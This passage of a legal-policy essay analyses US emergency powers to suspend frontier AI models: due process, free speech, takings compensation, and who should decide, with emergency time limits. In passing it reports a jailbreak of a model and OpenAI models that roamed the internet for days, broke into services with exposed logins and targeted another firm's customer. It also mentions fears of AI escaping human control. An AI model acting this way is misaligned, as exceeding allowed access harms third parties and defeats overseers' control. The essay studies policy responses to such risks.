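A challenge to the whole statute would probably fail, because the question in *Hodel* was whether the procedure was "itself incapable" of giving companies due process, and under this bill a court can order disclosure or grant a stay. Predictions of misuse would not help much, even if they are right, because under *Hodel* a court would want a record of bad orders first. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, made one such prediction to Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), saying the power was "far more likely to be used in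 the wrong ways" than to stop future cyber intrusions. A developer would have a better chance of overturning a particular order that officials issued without evidence or kept in force after the danger had passed.

### What a judge can decide in a few days

Courts can rule quickly when they have to. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would in effect ban the video app TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. The company and a group of users asked the Supreme Court to block the law on 16 December 2024. The justices heard the case on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law a week later, two days before it took effect.

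But in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch called his observations "tentative" and wrote that he lacked the certainty he would have liked. The justices also had a great deal to work from, because officials had studied TikTok for years and negotiated with ByteDance over other solutions, and an appeals court had already ruled on the law. After an order like the one in June, a judge might have only one statement from the government, another from the developer, and no time for outside experts to examine either.

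Some technical disputes would still be manageable because experts can repeat the tests. A neutral expert could have taken the tasks in Amazon's report, run them on Fable 5 and several weaker models, and compared the results, perhaps within a day or two. In *Mathews*, the Court trusted written medical reports more than evidence that depended on a witness's credibility. Logs from a repeatable test are closer to medical reports, if both sides accept the test and the logs are complete.

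It is much harder to predict what a jailbreak might allow someone to do next. A judge with a week to decide would mostly have to choose how far to trust the officials' prediction.

TikTok argued before the Supreme Court that China was unlikely to demand TikTok users' data because it had better ways to spy. The Court replied that the government needed only to draw a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and that its "informed judgment" on national security deserved substantial respect. This deference would help the government defend an order to suspend or roll back an AI system, since officials will often have to act before anyone has misused the system.

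However, the Court was reviewing a law that Congress had passed by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, on a record that took years to build. A department that orders a suspension within a day of hearing about a problem gives a court much less informed judgement to defer to. Judges may defer anyway, as the D.C. Circuit did when it left the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in force.

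A judge can avoid the technical dispute by asking whether officials followed the law. It takes little expertise to check whether the right official made the required finding, whether any evidence supports it, and whether anyone considered a milder measure. The California judge in Anthropic's other case found several such failures without having to decide how safe Claude was.

Speed makes the problem of secret evidence worse. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case on the public record, without relying on classified material that the government had filed. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this because TikTok's lawyers could not see the material and so could not show that it was wrong. He suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might look for a fair way to use such evidence.

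In AI cases, a developer's security-cleared lawyers and engineers could examine the evidence under a promise of secrecy. Anthropic had supplied Mythos to the National Security Agency, so it probably had such people. Their technical knowledge would help the judge, who would otherwise hear only the government's explanation of the evidence. But if the secret is the identity of a spy who has seen a foreign government misuse the model, officials may refuse to share it with anyone at the company.

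### Whether customers can sue

To sue in federal court, a customer must show an injury that the government caused and that a ruling would probably fix. Businesses that lost access to Fable 5 in June were clearly injured. The government would argue that Anthropic's choice of how to comply caused the injury, but that argument is weak if the order predictably led to a total withdrawal, and weaker if officials wanted that result.

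The TikTok law did not regulate the platform's users, but the Supreme Court decided their free-speech claims along with the company's. It accepted that effectively banning a platform with 170 million American users "certainly burdens those users' expressive activity". People who use an AI model to write, research or read could make a similar claim.

A customer's due process claim would be weaker than the developer's, because the government would not be taking anything from the customer directly. A hospital, for example, might have a contract with the developer and lose the service under an order addressed only to the developer. Unless Congress gives customers a right to be heard, courts will probably leave it mostly to developers to argue about hearings.

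Customers' lawsuits matter most when the developer prefers not to sue. In June, Legion LegalTech sued while Anthropic negotiated. Such a case may continue after the controls end, because the exception the Supreme Court applied in *Sloan* can cover orders that end before they can be fully litigated. According to Jones Day, the D.C. Circuit revived Ralls's claims about the committee's interim orders for a similar reason. A lower court had dismissed those claims because the president's order had replaced the interim orders.

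### Whether shutting down a model restricts speech

In *Hodel*, the Court accepted a hearing held after the government has acted "where only property rights are concerned". A developer will therefore try to show that an order also affects speech, while the government will argue that the order only switches off a machine.

The strength of the developer's free-speech argument depends on which part of the model an order restricts. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people produce with it. They doubt that it protects the weights, and they don't think a model has speech rights of its own. On this view, an order that only stopped a company from copying a weights file abroad would raise few free-speech problems, and fewer than an order that stopped people from using a chatbot to write.

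The nearest software case was also about export licences. In the 1990s a researcher named Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program that federal rules treated as a munition. A district judge agreed that software could be speech and that the licence requirement restricted it. As Mark and Scher read the later appeal, the judges did not extend that protection to object code, which instructs a machine rather than a person. The case is not binding precedent, but if another court followed it, a developer might win protection for its training methods but not for the weights they produce.

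A developer could also compare itself to an editor, since it trains its model to answer in some ways and not others. The Supreme Court has treated a company's selection and presentation of content as speech. The comparison is weaker for AI because an editor sees an article before printing it, whereas a developer doesn't know what its model will write.

A lawsuit over Colorado's AI law might have clarified this. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, claiming the law would force developers to change their models' answers to suit the state's views. The US Justice Department intervened two weeks later to try to invalidate the law. But the two sides agreed to pause enforcement before any judge ruled on xAI's argument, according to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

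### What the TikTok ruling allows

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law after assuming, without deciding, that it restricted speech. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought earlier cases left no doubt that the First Amendment applied. The more important question was whether the law targeted what people said on TikTok.

If the government restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. A restriction unrelated to content faces an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive option.

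The Court applied the easier test because the government's aim of stopping China from collecting Americans' data did not depend on what users posted. It called its ruling inherently narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

An AI order could fall on either side of this line. If a model breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did in July, the government can say it is stopping an act. If officials issued an order because a chatbot criticised the president or gave answers they thought were politically biased, the government would find it much harder to describe the order as unrelated to content.

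The June order is a difficult case in between. One of the Court's reasons for calling the TikTok law neutral was that TikTok and its users could not escape it by changing what they said. Anthropic did something close to that when it got Fable 5 back after adding a filter that blocks certain requests, which suggests that the government objected to particular answers. The government would reply that it cared about what exploit code does when someone runs it. But the Court has said that a rule can also depend on content if it defines speech by its function or purpose.

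A shutdown order could survive strict scrutiny. The appeals court in the TikTok case assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law, although Srinivasan preferred the easier test (Ginsburg and Srinivasan, 2024). If the government had good evidence that a model was helping people make a biological weapon, an order of suitable scope would surely meet either standard.

The government would have more trouble justifying a broad order issued in haste. TikTok had 270 days to comply and could avoid the ban if ByteDance gave up control, and Gorsuch stressed that officials had spent years looking for alternatives. In June the government demanded immediate compliance and offered no comparable way to avoid the restriction. Even under the easier test, ignoring milder measures already known to work would weaken the government's case. This would matter little on the first night of an AI emergency,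 when no such measure may exist, but more once the developer had a working filter.

The order's focus on foreigners only partly helps the government's case. The Court noted that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the government could argue the same about many of Fable 5's overseas users. But Americans lost access too, and that argument wouldn't answer their claims.

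Mark and Scher are fairly optimistic about rules that restrict access to a model through an API. They class such rules as administrative prior restraints, which are licensing systems that control speech in advance but may be accepted by courts if the procedures are sound. By contrast, they say the government could justify classifying AI research as secret only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A suspension order without clear standards or prompt review would lack the procedures their optimism depends on.

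### When officials are punishing a critic

If a company proves that the government issued an order to punish it for criticism, such as Anthropic's statements about military AI, it matters much less whether a model's answers are speech, because the company's criticism is itself protected speech. A judge can decide a retaliation claim largely from emails, memos and the sequence of events. Officials' national security expertise deserves less weight on this claim because the dispute is about why they acted.

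The government can still win if it shows that it would have issued the same order without the bad motive. The TikTok ruling applied similar reasoning to a law with two purposes. The Court was satisfied that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone, so it did not decide whether Congress could act to stop China from manipulating what Americans saw on the app. If a model really was about to help someone attack a hospital, the government could defend suspending it even if the official who signed the order disliked the company.

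When officials single out one speaker without a persuasive reason, courts may doubt that they are pursuing their stated aim. The government may still address a problem one part at a time, and it had a good reason to treat TikTok differently. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things would help it in court, both by making the danger look smaller and by making the choice of target look suspicious.

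There is some evidence of retaliation in the June case, though less than in the Pentagon dispute. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. He also quoted Defense Secretary Hegseth, who celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to drop Anthropic.

Hegseth's comment is weak evidence of the Commerce Department's motive, because he ran a different department and was writing after the order. Commerce also acted after warnings from other companies, and the administration's later request to OpenAI makes it less likely that it was targeting only Anthropic. A court would need to see Commerce's internal messages from 11 and 12 June to know whether Anthropic's earlier criticism affected the decision.

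## Whether the government must pay

A developer that defeats a suspension order in court gets its model back, but usually not the revenue it lost in the meantime. To recover that money, it would have to show that the government took its property. Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, private property may not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". Courts nearly always require payment when officials take control of a business, but seldom when officials only forbid it to do something. A takings claim is about who should bear the cost of the order, so the owner doesn't have to prove that the order was wrong.

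### Coal mines and gold mines

On 1 May 1943, President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of coal mines threatened by a national strike. The mines' officials ran them as agents of the government, which required the mines to fly the American flag and display placards reading "United States Property!" One owner, Pewee Coal, sued after losing $36,128.96 during the seizure, which ended in October. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the government had taken the mine, but they split five to four in upholding a lower court's award of $2,241.26 to Pewee, mainly for a pay rise that a federal board had recommended.

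The U.S. government did not compensate the owners of gold mines it closed during World War II. In October 1942 the War Production Board, which managed wartime industry, ordered the mines to close because it wanted to save equipment and hoped their workers would move to copper mines. Owners had to stop breaking new ore within seven days and stop everything except upkeep within 60. The board exempted small mines and let owners appeal by letter if the order caused exceptional hardship. It lifted the order after almost 33 months.

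The owners won in a lower court, which thought the order arbitrary, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The government had never occupied or used the mines, and only wanted them to stop using equipment and labour. Justice Burton called the owners' losses incidental to a lawful wartime regulation. Fewer miners than hoped had moved to copper, but he thought the board had made a reasoned decision.

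Justice Harlan dissented. He pointed out that the government had wanted only to have the mines idle, which it achieved, and that physically seizing them would have had the same consequences. He thought an owner's right to payment should not depend on whether officials had taken physical possession.

Harlan's objection applies even more strongly to a hosted AI model, because officials can make one unavailable without entering a building. But later cases have reinforced the majority's distinction. A government that wants to avoid paying therefore has a reason to order a developer to stop running a model rather than take it over, even if the developer loses just as much.

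### Destruction to prevent a greater harm

The government can sometimes destroy property without paying for it. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army blew up oil terminals there to keep the enemy from using them. The government later paid for the fuel and transport equipment the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the Supreme Court held that it did not have to pay for them. The Court compared the demolition to pulling down a few houses to stop a fire from spreading through a town.

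Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, would have made the government pay. He wrote that the terminals were not a public nuisance and that the army had destroyed them to help win the war. He argued that when the government uses one person's property for the common good, "the public purse" should bear the loss.

Suppose thieves were copying a model's weights and officials ordered the developer to erase them before the copying finished. *Caltex* would help the government argue that it owed nothing. It would help much less if officials ordered the deletion weeks later, when they had time to secure the weights instead.

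### Temporary bans and pandemic closures

Since 1922 the Supreme Court has accepted that a regulation can go so far that it amounts to a taking. The usual test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. A court considers three factors:

- how much the rule costs the owner;
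- how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner invested;
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a physical invasion.

The owner of Grand Central lost, and most claims under this test fail. A stricter rule requires payment when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe tried to use that rule against a 32-month ban on building. Marien (2025) explains in *TakeTok* that the Court looked at the property over its whole life, so a temporary ban had not removed all its value. But the Court suggested that bans lasting over a year deserve special scepticism.

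Most courts that ruled on pandemic closures followed this reasoning. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), Pennsylvania's highest court rejected a takings claim against the governor's order closing businesses that he did not consider life-sustaining. The court relied on *Tahoe-Sierra* and held that the businesses had lost the use of their premises only temporarily, to protect public health.

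In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court let landlords pursue a claim that the federal ban on evictions had physically taken their property by making them house tenants who weren't paying. An order forcing an AI developer to keep serving certain customers would be a little closer to that case than an order to switch a model off.

*Darby* may also help a developer that thinks its suspension was illegal. The Supreme Court had already found that the health agency probably lacked authority for the eviction ban, and the government argued that an unauthorised act could not be a taking. The appeals court disagreed because the agency had been trying in good faith to carry out a law within its normal duties. Anthropic could make a similar argument if a court found that export law did not cover hosted models.

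### An 18-day suspension

A developer bringing a takings claim over the June suspension would first have to identify the property it says was taken. That could be its customer contracts or its model weights. Musser (2026) notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secret law can protect weights and that the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The developer would then have to prevail under the three *Penn Central* factors.

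The first factor, economic impact, favours the government. If a model would earn $1 billion in a year at a steady rate, losing 18 days would cost about $49 million, or 5% of the total. The Supreme Court has said that even a landowner who loses 95% of a property's value may not be entitled to payment. The developer could argue that the days just after a launch matter more, because customers who switch to a rival may not return. A court would probably reject an attempt to measure the loss against those 18 days alone, because *Tahoe-Sierra* rules out that approach for land. Revenue from Anthropic's other models, which stayed on sale, would make the loss look smaller still.

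In the gold mine litigation, the lower court dismissed the claims of three companies that had not shown they could have kept operating without the order. An AI developer would likewise have to show that a government order caused its loss, which would be harder if the model was about to go offline for repairs anyway.

Of the factors courts weigh, the developer's expectations favour it most. It needed no licence to release the model, the executive order of 2 June had just disclaimed mandatory licensing, and the export-control bureau had treated cloud computing as outside its rules. In *Monsanto*, the company had a strong claim for the period when a statute guaranteed the secrecy of its data and the government used the data anyway. But the executive order contained no such guarantee and left export controls in place.

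The government would rely on *Chang v. United States* (1988), in which American engineers lost contracts with a Libyan oil company because of emergency sanctions. The court held that anyone doing business abroad must expect the government to respond to world events. Marien argues more broadly that companies trading internationally should expect even a total ban on national security grounds. That argument goes too far for the June order, because the engineers in *Chang* knew relations with Libya were deteriorating when they signed, whereas Anthropic was selling mostly to ordinary users, many of them in the United States.

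Later developers will have a weaker argument on this factor, because they have seen what happened to Fable 5. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it. Developers can hardly be expected to know its terms. But if Congress passes a shutdown law, anyone who releases a model afterwards will know that officials can suspend it.

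The third factor also favours the government, since officials neither ran the models nor took possession of them. The developer could complain that the order singled it out and, as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* argues, that the order was issued without a formal process. But the Supreme Court held in 2005 that whether a rule achieves its purpose is a due process question and does not belong in a takings test. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same things would therefore help it challenge the order but do little for a compensation claim.

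Under these factors, Anthropic would probably lose a takings claim over the 18-day suspension. A suspension of a year or more would be a much closer case.

### A permanent shutdown

A permanent shutdown could destroy nearly all of a model's value. *Central Eureka* and *Tahoe-Sierra* do not directly cover that, since both concerned temporary bans. But the Supreme Court has so far applied its rule on total loss only to land, and it has said that owners of other property should know a new regulation might make their property worthless. Musser notes that one judge applied the rule to trade secrets in a 2002 case about cigarette ingredients, but a colleague who reached the same result thought the rule should cover only land.

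The government would also cite cases on dangerous property. In 1887 the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas ban on brewing beer and ruled that the state owed brewers no compensation, because a ban on uses that endanger the community is not a taking. A century later a federal appeals court applied this idea to a nuclear fuel plant in South Carolina and rejected its owners' claim for compensation. They had spent over $200 million when President Carter opposed licensing such plants because he worried that their plutonium could end up in weapons.

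*Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States of America* (1988) is an imperfect guide to AI. According to the Justice Department's brief, the plant's owners needed a licence to operate it and built it knowing that they might not get one. Regulators had let them continue construction "at their own risk". A frontier AI developer needs no such licence and may already have years of lawful sales.

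TikTok's takings claim failed in the D.C. Circuit in 2024 because its owner could sell the app instead of closing it. If the government permanently bans a start-up's only model, the start-up may have nothing left to sell. It would then have a serious takings claim unless officials could show that the model was dangerous. In that case it would probably lose, because courts rarely make the government pay for stopping a real hazard.

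### A takeover of the servers

If officials moved into a developer's data centre and ran its models, the government would almost certainly have to pay. *Pewee Coal* involved a similar situation, and in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) the Supreme Court held that even temporarily appropriating a right of access to property is a taking. Congress also requires compensation if regulators occupy or operate a private nuclear plant.

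Seizing part of a company would also be a taking. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, makes this argument about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take 50% of the stock of major AI companies, comparing it to seizing half of a house.

The amount would be harder to settle. When the government temporarily uses a business, it ordinarily owes the reasonable value of that use. After a wartime seizure of a laundry, the Supreme Court also allowed payment for the value of the laundry's customer relationships. In *Pewee Coal*, four justices thought the government must bear all the operating losses of a business it runs. Justice Reed, whose vote decided the case, would have made it pay only for losses its own actions caused. The difference could be worth billions of dollars to an AI developer that was already losing money.

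If the government holds the weights, it takes on a further risk, because a trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public. If officials leaked the weights, the developer could seek compensation for the value of the secret as well as for the use of its servers. AI companies are willing to bring such claims. Musser reports that xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, though a judge refused to block the law in March because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secret.

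The government might not have to pay for a very brief takeover. If officials entered a data centre for an hour only to disconnect a model that was attacking a power grid, the government could rely on *Caltex* and argue that it was preventing a disaster, not using the servers.

### Should Congress pay anyway?

The Constitution sets a minimum for compensation, and Congress could choose to pay for suspensions that courts would not call takings. One reason to do so is that developers might comply faster. On 12 June Anthropic kept its models running for hours after officials first asked it to withdraw them. A developer that expected compensation would have less to lose by complying first and arguing later.

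Having to pay could also make officials more careful. A department that had to justify to Congress the expense of compensating a large developer for lost revenue would probably try harder to find a narrower order, and might respond sooner to the developer's proposed fixes.

The opposing worry is that having to pay will make officials hesitate when they should act. In *Caltex*, the Court recalled a story about the Great Fire of London in 1666, in which the lord mayor refused to have 40 wooden houses pulled down because he feared being liable for trespass, and half the city burned. But the mayor feared having to pay personally, whereas an American official would be spending public money. If the money came from a general government fund, officials would have little reason to hesitate, but also little reason to be careful. Charging the department's own budget would make them both more hesitant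 and more careful.

Compensation might also reward a company for building something dangerous. The gold miners and the oil companies in Manila had done nothing wrong, unlike a developer that skipped safety tests. If such a developer knew the public would cover its losses, it would have less reason to test its next model.

These arguments favor compensating the developer only if a later review finds that the model did not pose the danger officials feared and that the developer did not cause the mistake by hiding information. The payment could cover a fixed share of lost revenue up to a cap, so officials facing an uncertain threat would know the most an error could cost. Developers would still bear the cost of suspending a model that was dangerous.

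Congress would need someone to decide these claims. Musser recommends building a compensation procedure into AI laws that might take trade secrets, and points to the pesticide law in *Monsanto*, which sent valuation disputes to arbitration before they could reach a court. Such a procedure makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law. The same approach could work for suspensions, although arbitrators would have to estimate what a model would have earned in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks.

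### Who bears customers' losses

Customers may have to bear their own losses even if the government compensates the developer. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a good price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had ended the contract without taking it, and owed the buyer nothing.

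A supplier to the South Carolina nuclear plant also lost its claim, as did the plant's owners. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988), decided by the Federal Circuit, the supplier had built a costly fleet of equipment to carry spent fuel to the plant. The fleet became useless when the plant could not open. A software firm that had built its product on a suspended model would be in much the same position.

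A firm that loses access to a suspended AI system might get a refund for service it had paid for and not received. It would have more trouble recovering lost sales from the developer, because many commercial contracts excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from performing. Business interruption insurance may not cover the lost sales either, because policies often require physical damage to property. Most American courts rejected restaurants' claims after the pandemic closures for that reason.

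The case for helping customers is in some ways stronger than the case for paying developers, since customers did not build the model and could not have made it safer. But an order against a popular model could produce thousands of claims, many of them hard to verify, and full compensation would give businesses less reason to keep a backup. Congress could limit payments to hospitals and other essential services that had a tested fallback and still suffered serious losses.

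## Who should hold the power, and how it ends

Compensation can repair some of the damage from a bad order, but the right decision-maker might prevent the order. By autumn 2026, American politicians had proposed giving the decision to a cabinet secretary, state officials or the developers. Others opposed creating any new power yet. Whoever decides can fail to stop a dangerous system, or can stop a safe one for political reasons.

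Public opinion may make officials worry more about failing to stop a dangerous system than about shutting down a harmless one. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity". Voters would probably forgive an official who shut down a harmless model.

### A cabinet secretary

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to the secretary of homeland security. Lieu's case for the bill is mostly about dangerous systems that nobody stops. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models roamed the internet for four days in July, used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services, and targeted a customer of another AI company.

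A cabinet secretary can act within hours, has access to intelligence reports and loses no revenue when a model goes offline, but can't stop a problem that nobody has reported.

The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the secretary of commerce, whose department sent the June letter to Anthropic. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That wording clearly covers a model that a developer has never released, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not. It also lets the secretary act before anything has happened.

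Both bills do less to prevent political misuse. A president who dislikes a developer can ask a secretary for an order and dismiss the secretary for refusing. The AI Kill Switch Act requires consultation with two other senior officials, but the president can dismiss them too. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic shows that the risk is real. A federal judge found that officials were punishing the company for criticising them, although the D.C. Circuit saw no retaliation in the parallel case. A judge would be a better check than another cabinet member, because the president cannot dismiss judges.

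### The company

Senator Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch but let the developer decide when to use it. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent, so one objection was enough to block it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he argued that AI systems able to improve themselves could, at worst, escape effective human control.

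The developer usually knows the model best and can stop it fastest. If the developer holds the power to suspend or roll back the model, no official can use that power against a critic. But the developer earns money while the model runs, and it may miss the danger, as OpenAI did. It could also cut off a customer for political reasons, which is roughly what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. Most customers could then switch to a rival, but a government order could cover the rivals as well.

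### A state with court review

California's panel would let state officials act only if the developer didn't, subject to court review. Its main advantage over the federal bills is that officials would know more about the model when an emergency began. Independent organisations licensed by the state would test models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News reports. Officials would then rely less on the developer's account or on a phone call from one of its competitors.

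The testers would still need the developers' cooperation. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters. The panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to models, rather than letting developers choose and hire their own.

A governor can have political motives too. Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, released the recommendations with an attack on President Trump's record on AI. California is also home to some of the largest developers, so a future governor might hesitate to shut down a major employer. Court review and the least-restrictive rule would help against an unjustified order, but neither would make a reluctant governor act. These developers also serve users worldwide, so a governor's order could cut off people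 in Ohio or Germany who can't vote in California.

### No new power yet

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked Kennedy's bill because he thought Congress should understand the technology first. He warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy said another study could cause more delay. A high cost threshold like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act would answer part of Paul's objection, because it would exempt a small firm's prescription checker. But the exemption would not protect the checker if officials shut down the frontier model it ran on.

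Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that a legal requirement could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and then stop, instead of competing to be safer. He also noted that American law does not govern Chinese systems. The article compares AI to commercial drones, a market that China came to dominate while American companies faced years of approvals and paperwork. It also describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which Congress abandoned partly because it would have created a single point of failure and threatened free speech.

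These are reasonable objections to a badly drafted law. But even without a new law, the government has a way to stop AI models, because the Commerce Department found one in export law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. While Paul's committee studied the subject, officials could still stop a safe model by stretching an old statute, but they might be unable to stop a dangerous one if its users were all American.

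### Amodei's proposal

On 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release, Anthropic's chief executive called for a government power over models like his own. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before anyone may fly them. Models above a certain amount of computing power would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers:

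- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wants the power limited to those four dangers, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", though he doesn't specify the form of protection in his list.

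Two days later the Commerce Department sent its letter. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* compares the essay with that order. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could have reversed Fable 5's release, because the alleged danger was a cyber risk and so fell within his limits. But it would have had to consider a third party's assessment, and a competent tester would probably have checked whether weaker models could do the same things.

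Limiting the power to four dangers therefore protects less than it appears to. An official could not cite a chatbot's politics as grounds for using the power, but one with a grudge could cite cybersecurity instead. The outside assessment is the more useful safeguard, provided the tester already knows the model well enough to report within a day or two of a new danger appearing.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. That accusation has some basis, since a rich company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a new competitor. A computing threshold would spare the smallest developers, but not a challenger training its first frontier model.

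None of these arrangements prevents both errors. A company is the least likely to stop a safe model for political reasons, but it may leave a dangerous one running, and for a cabinet secretary the risks are roughly reversed. The best combination is probably an official who can act first but soon needs a judge's approval, with testers independent of both the official and the developer. Even this would do little good if the order could continue indefinitely.

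### Why American emergencies rarely end

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after discovering that emergencies from 1933, 1950, 1970 and 1971 were all still in force. The Act ended the powers that rested on those declarations and set rules for new declarations. A president must publish the declaration and identify the statutes he intends to use. The emergency expires after a year unless he gives notice that he is continuing it. Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

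The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against a vote by the House of Representatives alone to reverse immigration officials' decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student, stay in the country. The ruling also cast doubt on votes by both houses that never went to the president, so in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

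Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes two-thirds of both houses, so the support of 34 senators is enough to keep one going. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of overriding him. The first such resolution to become law ended the Covid emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden had planned to end it himself.

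About 50 declared emergencies are in force. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. An annual expiry date does little to limit an emergency power if the person who benefits from it can renew it by signing a notice. The number of emergencies doesn't prove that presidents are clinging to power, though, because most of the 50 support economic sanctions, which members of Congress often favour.

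The National Emergencies Act's renewal requirement is a weak limit, and it would not apply to most AI orders. It covers orders under IEEPA, which requires a declared emergency, but it did not cover the June controls because export law requires no declaration. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require one either, so an order under it would not need renewal.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind. The president could act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. A simple majority of both houses could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution is milder, requiring a majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

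Ackerman wanted an emergency to end unless Congress voted to continue it. Congress now needs two-thirds of each house to stop a determined president. Under his plan, the president would need the votes of 80 senators to extend the emergency after about six and a half months, so 21 could end it by voting no. He expected support to fall as the initial panic faded. He also wanted the opposition to hold a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency, so that the members with the most reason to look for abuses would get the information.

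If Congress had applied Ackerman's timetable to AI suspensions, the 18-day controls on Anthropic would have needed at least one congressional vote. Officials would have had to explain the jailbreak to Congress within two weeks or let the controls lapse.

The rule works less well if a model is still dangerous after seven months. A fifth of the Senate could put it back into service, perhaps because its developer was a large employer in their states. Ackerman designed the rising majorities to control broad powers over a whole population, and the case for them is weaker when an order covers a single faulty product. Congress could instead apply them to the secretary's overall power to issue emergency orders, and move a model with a proven fault into ordinary regulation, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a simpler reform that Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019, would have ended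 most national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them.

### Posner and Vermeule's reply

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, doubt that such timetables would hold in a crisis. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that the executive has the information, speed and secrecy needed in an emergency, and that judges and legislators who second-guess it have no systematic advantage. They also reject the idea that emergency powers only grow. *The Executive Unbound* (2010) extends the argument, using the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008 as its main examples. In both, Congress acted after the executive did and gave it broad new authority. They think politics restrains a president more than law does, because a president cannot govern well without voters' trust.

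Speed is the best argument for giving this power to the executive, and an AI emergency may move faster than any bank panic. If a model were copying itself onto other companies' servers, an official would need to act on the first day, without waiting for a committee hearing. But that is no reason to keep Congress from voting two weeks later. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion rescue about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, and in 1933 it approved the bank holiday in a day. Neither vote was very careful, which supports Posner and Vermeule's view that legislators mostly defer. Putting an expiry date on the approval at least makes them return to the subject when they know more.

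Political restraint is also less reliable when an order applies to only one company. Voters felt the bank holiday directly, but most would not notice the loss of one chatbot among several, and some would be pleased. A president might therefore lose no support over an unfair order.

Posner and Vermeule argue that a president with good motives will want the public to trust those motives, and can earn that trust by accepting outside constraints, such as appointing political opponents or promising to follow an independent commission. Officials who suspended a model for good reasons would have the same incentive to let an outside tester check their evidence. But officials with bad motives won't volunteer, so a statute would have to require the check in every case.

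### What Canada learned afterwards

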